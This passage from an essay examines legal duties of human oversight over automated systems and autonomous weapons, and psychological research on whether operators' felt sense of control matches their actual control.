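Britain has changed the law to protect some people in this position. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead, according to the policy institute interface. The protection applies to users of cars that the authorities have approved for self-driving. A test driver whose job is to watch the road would probably not benefit.

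### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, and its aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company that provides a system must make it possible for overseers, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
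- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two qualified people must normally separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

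Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. The last two items concern causal power and self-control, and the first and third concern knowledge. They object that the list is a loose collection that mixes definite requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. It also covers the system's output but not its input, though the console operator needs to see the radar readings as well as the label. The item on automation bias is also weak, because a person can be fully aware that she tends to trust machines too much and still do it, as the trained doctors did. Article 14 also does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch the system's mistakes.

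These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had come into force and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover. The Act excludes systems that are only for military use, so Article 14 would never apply to the air-defence console.

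The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary from one weapon to another, and the directive does not require a human decision on each attack. Interfaces must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the state of the system, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

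Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this special approval, and the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, even if a program finds and ranks them for her. The console would probably qualify because its operator has to approve each launch, whether or not she reads the screen. The definition does require her to keep control over the choice of target, and one could argue that an operator who approves launches without checking them doesn't. But the directive has no test for this, so it gives manufacturers the same incentive that worries Wagner in data protection law, since adding a person may be easier than passing the review.

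International rules on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves are still under negotiation. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes the concern that users of such weapons may not know exactly what they will strike, or when and where. The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's presentation. Drafts of the report had used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which bdnews24 (2026) describes as a way to ensure that these weapons comply with the laws of war.

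The convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations a month earlier. Around 100 countries had pressed for binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty.

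The phrase about context does not specify when a person has to exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegates whether people could control some systems indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Another UN transcript records that, after the group adopted its report, Türkiye said it did not read the references to judgement and control as setting a new legal standard or requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

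Türkiye's reading could be right for a commander who sends a weapon into an area he has studied, with limits he has chosen. It would be harder to defend for a console operator who is supposed to provide the judgement and has eight seconds to do it. An instrument could cover both cases by requiring states to show who is meant to catch the weapon's mistakes and how often that person catches them in tests.

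## Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency. This feeling might not match the control an operator actually has. Someone who catches most of a weapon's mistakes might still feel that the machine does everything, while someone who catches none might feel firmly in charge. Engineers study the sense of agency because operators who lose it may also stop paying attention. Some researchers have suggested that it could also help to show whether a machine is under meaningful human control.

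### Asking people how much control they felt

The simplest way to measure the feeling of control is to ask participants to rate it after a task, for instance by scoring their control over an object on a screen from 1 to 7. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to give each a different rating, even if all of them felt the same. In many experiments, for example, ratings fall steadily as the researchers lengthen the delay between an action and its effect, although participants still recognise that they caused the effect. People may also report what they know instead of what they feel, as when someone who has just watched a computer do a job says that she didn't do it.

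Researchers therefore also look for signs that depend less on a person's opinion. One is that a touch feels weaker when people produce it themselves, which is why they can't tickle themselves. But Wen and colleagues consider this effect unsuitable as a measure when the result of an action may come more than 200 milliseconds later, as it often does with machines.

### Timing a button press

In 2002, Patrick Haggard and his colleagues reported a more useful sign of feeling in control, which they called intentional binding. When a person presses a key and a tone follows, she perceives the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, so the interval between them feels shorter.

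In the original procedure, the participant watches a clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. She reports where the hand was when an event occurred, in four separate blocks of trials:

- She presses a key, no tone follows, and she reports the time of the press.
- A tone sounds without a press, and she reports the time of the tone.
- She presses a key that causes a tone 250 ms later, and reports the time of the press.
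- She does the same, but reports the time of the tone.

The first two blocks are necessary because people misjudge the timing of even single events. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes an online experiment in which 76 people, on average, judged a press on its own to be 52 ms earlier than it was and a tone on its own to be 18 ms later. The table combines these figures with invented results for the other two blocks.

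| Event | Error when it occurs alone | Error when the press causes the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 52 ms early | 32 ms early | 20 ms later |
| Tone | 18 ms late | 22 ms early | 40 ms earlier |

The two shifts add up to 60 ms of binding, which we would miss without the baselines. The press seems 32 ms early and the tone seems 22 ms early, so they seem 260 ms apart, slightly longer than the true interval. But if people made the same errors as when they judge each event alone, the press and the tone would seem 320 ms apart.

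Many studies of machines use a quicker method, in which participants estimate the interval between the press and the tone, and researchers subtract the true interval from the estimate. If the tone comes after 750 ms and a participant says 600, the result is −150 ms. A more negative number means stronger binding. This method can't show whether the perceived time of the press or of the tone has shifted. With either method, the estimates vary so much that researchers have to average many trials, so they could not use binding to tell whether an operator felt in control of one particular launch.

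### Prediction and inference

According to the comparator model, when a person moves, her brain uses the command it sends to her muscles to predict what she will see and feel. If the prediction matches what happens, she has a sense of agency, the feeling that she did it. If it doesn't match, that feeling weakens.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that people infer their agency, much as they infer other causes. They conclude that they caused an action if a matching thought came just before it and nothing else seems to have caused it. In an experiment he published with Betsy Sparrow and Lea Winerman in 2004, participants watched themselves in a mirror while a person hidden behind them moved her arms where theirs would normally be. Participants who heard an instruction before each movement felt more control over the arms. They had sent no command to those arms, so the comparator model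 can't explain the feeling.

Inference can also continue after the act. *It's Not My Fault* reports an experiment with monetary gains and losses in which binding was weaker when an action had a negative outcome. Many researchers now combine the two explanations and hold that people use both their predictions and what they know about the situation, relying more on whichever is more informative at the time.

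Both explanations have the worrying implication that the operator at the console should feel she controls the launch even if the reject button is disconnected and the missile would have flown anyway. She intends to approve, presses the button, and sees the launch she expected, so the outcome matches her prediction and fits the thought that came before it. Neither process depends on what would have happened if she had pressed something else.

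### Whether binding depends on intention

Haggard's team also used magnetic pulses to the brain to make participants press the key involuntarily. The press and the tone then seemed further apart instead of closer together, as *To Bind or Not to Bind?* recounts. This result is the main reason for connecting binding with intention, and *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* still holds that binding requires both intention and causation.

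Marc Buehner argued that causation is enough to produce temporal binding. In his experiments, people also expected an event earlier when they understood that a mechanical device would cause it. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* likewise cites a study in which children aged 4 to 11 showed similar binding whether they or a machine started the sequence. With adults, some experiments have found stronger binding for a person's own actions and others haven't. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* attributes the early results partly to poor methods, and notes that where later experiments did find an effect of intention, it was rather small.

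This view still does not easily explain the effect of the magnetic pulses, but *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers an explanation. In its model, people who judge that one event caused another adjust their estimate of the interval between them towards the length they expect. This can make the interval seem shorter or longer, depending on how late they sense the movement, and they sense an involuntary twitch differently from a deliberate press.

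The dispute is unresolved, but it already limits what binding can show about an operator. If perceived causation produces most of the effect, strong binding is mainly evidence that she connects the press with the launch, not that she chose the launch, still less that she could have prevented it.

### An autopilot and a joystick

Research on how much control people feel over automated machines began largely with a small experiment on a flight simulator. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked 13 people at the French aerospace laboratory, none of them experienced at flying, to supervise an aircraft on a screen. When another aircraft appeared in its path, participants at the lowest level of automation chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At each higher level the computer took over one more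 of these steps, until at the highest level participants only watched.

After each trial, participants estimated the interval between the engagement of the command and a message showing whether it had resolved the conflict. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Binding and ratings both fell with each increase in automation.

At each of the first three levels, participants ended the trial with the same button press. The interval still seemed longer to them when the computer had chosen the heading, and longer again when it had also set the heading. Taking part in the choice seems to have mattered as well as pressing the button. If so, an operator who only approves recommendations will feel less control than one who picks her own targets.

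The result for full automation is harder to interpret because participants pressed nothing at that level. They timed the interval from a light and a sound, which is a different task. Automation also made no reliable difference to binding at the shortest delay, 750 ms. The ratings would have fallen even if people had only reported how much of the work they had done.

Later experiments showed that automation can also strengthen the feeling of control. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had participants use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Without their knowledge, a computer removed a percentage of their error. At the 90 per cent level, a participant who was 100 pixels off saw the cursor only 10 pixels off. Thirty people took part in each of two experiments and rated their control after every trial.

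| Error the computer removed | Felt control, compared with no help |
|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66%, 80%, 85% or 90% | No reliable difference |
| 95% or 100% | Lower |

Participants' ratings of their own performance, by contrast, kept rising as the computer gave more help. They seem to have taken credit for the computer's work as long as they could plausibly believe it was theirs. Ueda and colleagues suggest that with a little help, people can't easily tell what their own movements contribute, so they judge their control mainly by how well things are going. At 95 per cent, the cursor departs so clearly from their hand movements that they notice.

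Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which assistance raised felt control even among participants who knew about it, so this effect doesn't depend on being unaware of the help. A more likely reason for the difference from the flight simulator is that the joystick users were acting all the time. If they stopped moving for more than a second, the cursor disappeared. Berberian's participants lost whole steps of the task, whereas Ueda's kept making the same movements with less and less effect on the cursor.

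The figure of 90 per cent may not apply elsewhere. Ueda and colleagues expect people to keep feeling in control under even more automation when steering a vehicle like a tanker, which responds so slowly that they can't easily predict what it will do. If so, people could overestimate their control most when a machine's responses are hardest to predict.

### When the assistant makes mistakes

Both experiments used assistance that worked, whereas Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, varied how often the assistance was wrong. Participants saw a cloud of dots drifting left or right among randomly moving dots, and had to press the arrow key that would avoid the cloud. On some trials they chose the key themselves, and on others they had to press the key the computer chose. On half the trials the computer also displayed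 its confidence. A tone followed each press, and participants estimated the interval between the two. The researchers analysed the results of 34 people.

Binding was strongest with the least reliable system (−159 ms) and weakest with the most reliable (−127 ms), though only in trials where a confidence level was displayed. But participants rated the most reliable system as more useful, giving it 67 on a scale up to 100, compared with 45 for the least reliable.

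When the computer displayed no confidence, binding was stronger if the computer had chosen the key (−156 ms) than if the participant had (−121 ms). This is the opposite of what we would expect from the flight simulator results.

Vantrepotte and colleagues think that people put more mental effort into working with a poor assistant, and that binding reflects this effort. If so, the case for using binding to measure felt control is weaker, because an operator struggling with a bad machine may be working hard because she has so little control. The researchers did not ask participants to rate their control, since doing so might have influenced their opinions of the system. We therefore can't tell whether people felt more in control with the worst assistant or only perceived the press and the tone as closer together in time.

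### Sharing a steering wheel

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared drivers' feelings with their behaviour. Twenty-four people drove along a country road in virtual reality at a fixed speed, overtaking slower traffic. They controlled only the steering, and an automated system helped them in one of two ways. In haptic shared control, the driver and the system push on the wheel at the same time, so the driver feels the system's force and the system's motor meets the driver's resistance. In traded control, the system steers by itself until the driver pushes hard enough, then gives her full control. It gradually takes over again once she has stopped pushing for more than a second.

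On every automated drive, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The drivers knew that it might make mistakes and that they would have to intervene if it did. With shared control they reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a greater margin from the motorcyclist. They also reported feeling more in control and a stronger sense of working with the car, though the researchers treat the comparison of ratings as exploratory. The difference in reaction times also calls for some caution, because the researchers had to define the moment of reaction differently for the two systems.

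Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers who reported more control on a given drive had tended to react more slowly to the failure. Complacency could explain this, but George and colleagues doubt it, since shared control brought both more felt control and faster reactions. Their doubt seems too strong, because the analysis took account of which system the driver was using, and a driver could still become complacent on some drives with the same system. The researchers also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make a driver feel more in control. If so, a driver who nearly hits the motorcyclist and turns the wheel sharply could feel more in control afterwards than one who avoided him early with a small movement.

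Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when its steering conflicted less with theirs. But the car followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand and didn't adapt to the driver, so it seemed to understand those who happened to want to take the same path.

### Essays and implants

People who write with a chatbot decide what to ask for and can change every word, yet they may not feel that the result is theirs. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Those who used ChatGPT reported the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them accurately. Ownership of a text isn't the same as control over a movement, but the result resembles Berberian's. The ChatGPT users could accept or reject every sentence, but they had made fewer of the choices that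 led to it.

A brain implant lets researchers separate a person's command from the movement that follows. Serino and colleagues, in *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (2022), studied one paralysed man whose implant recorded signals from the part of the brain that controls movement. Software decoded the movement he was attempting and produced it for him, but the researchers sometimes gave him feedback that didn't match the decoded command. His sense of agency depended on the match, as the comparator model predicts. Signals related to that sense affected how well the device worked, so for him the feeling was more than a by-product of using it. This is only one case, though, and the match was between the feedback and what the software had decoded. If the software correctly decodes a passing thought and moves the arm, the feedback matches the thought, but the movement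 may not be the user's action.

### Feeling without control, and control without feeling

Wegner's participants had a feeling of control over arms they couldn't move. The operator with a disconnected reject button is a less extreme case, because her press does launch the missile, though she couldn't have stopped it. If she has approved every recommendation so far, nothing in her experience could have revealed the disconnection, and she may feel as much in control as a colleague whose reject button works.

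People can also feel less in control than they are. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews experiments in which the presence of another person or a robot reduced people's sense of agency, even when they had full control over what happened. It also describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to do something than when they did it themselves. A commander who sends a weapon, with precise limits, into an area he has studied could likewise feel that he has done very little, but that feeling does not reduce his part in the attack.

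### Using the feeling as evidence

In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) argues that this research supports the tracking condition. People often keep their sense of agency when a machine helps them reach their goal by overriding their immediate commands. For example, participants in a 2015 experiment by Wen and colleagues felt more control over a dot when a computer ignored any key press that would have moved it away from its target than when the computer carried out every press. Tiebosch compares this with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's suggestion that a machine should ignore a proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one.

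The comparison shows that their idea of control has some basis in ordinary experience. People care about reaching their goals, and many don't mind a machine correcting their mistakes. But the tracking condition concerns what a system would do if the relevant reasons were different, while the feeling of control depends largely on what actually happens. In Ueda's experiment, the computer always pulled the cursor towards the centre of the bar. If a participant had decided to follow the left edge, the cursor would still have stayed near the centre at the 90 per cent level. Participants felt in control because the researchers had programmed the computer to do the same task they had given the participants.

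In the flight simulator, the participants wanted to avoid the other aircraft and the automation was designed to do that, so it served their distal reason, but their sense of agency still fell. Tiebosch replies that the automation had taken away their chances to decide and to interact with the system. This explains the result well, but it makes the sense of agency depend on involvement, which tracking doesn't require. If a system is meant to track the reasons of lawmakers or commanders, its operator's feelings are no evidence of whether it does.

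George and colleagues are more cautious, noting that drivers may report feeling in control when they have little ability or authority to affect the outcome. They propose comparing such reports with behaviour. An air force could do this with the console in a simulator, giving operators a working reject button in some sessions and a disconnected one in others, with enough false alarms that they had reason to reject. If operators' ratings of control stayed the same, a high rating would not be evidence of control. If the ratings fell once operators had tried the disconnected button, this would show that the feeling can respond to a loss of control, but only after operators try to use the control they have lost.

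### The case for the feeling, and for faking it

There are still good reasons to want operators to feel in control. Pagliari and colleagues cite evidence that people attend more closely to events they feel they control, remember them better and monitor the results of their actions more carefully. Wen and colleagues describe a study in which reminders from the car got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but some still failed to prevent a crash. Feeling in control of the driving might have helped them.

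Feeling in control may also make people more willing to accept responsibility. A person who doesn't feel that she caused an outcome sees less reason to answer for it or learn from it. The overseers of the crashed drone who had no meaningful choice reacted in much this way. But George's drivers gave high ratings of responsibility with both steering systems, perhaps because the researchers had told them beforehand that they were responsible. Telling people they are responsible may be enough to make them accept responsibility, whether or not the machine lets them exercise it.

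The evidence that feeling in control improves performance is weaker than these arguments suggest. Berberian and his colleagues left for later research the question of whether systems that produce a stronger sense of agency also lead to better performance. In the driving simulator, a stronger feeling of control was associated with slower reactions. The 2023 experiment also casts doubt on a simple link between feeling in control and accepting a system, since binding was strongest with the system people liked least.

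A designer who wants the benefits of feeling in control could be tempted to produce that feeling without giving the operator much actual control. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution to continuous control may be enough to maintain operators' sense of agency while the machine provides nearly all the performance. George and colleagues observe that careful tuning may be enough to make a driver feel understood, even if the system doesn't really adapt to her. A manufacturer could use these findings to give an operator a joystick that has little effect on the machine, though neither group proposes deceiving anyone. Pagliari and colleagues say that illusions of control are common when people work with machines, and that designers have to weigh the ethical objections against benefits such as keeping the operator engaged.

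The illusion might be harmless in a game. At the console, it would encourage the operator to rely on a veto she doesn't have, and after a mistake she might sincerely tell an inquiry that she had been in control. Her testimony would then help to make her a moral crumple zone. The joystick's designers would know better than she did how little it could do, so what she said shouldn't count in their favour.

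Designers can often strengthen the feeling of control without misleading operators. Pagliari and colleagues describe a study by Le Goff and colleagues in which people supervising a system felt more in control, and found the system more acceptable, when it displayed what it was about to do. Such a message can also give an operator time to object. Before adding one to the console, the designers should check that the reject button is connected and that eight seconds is long enough to read the message and press the button.
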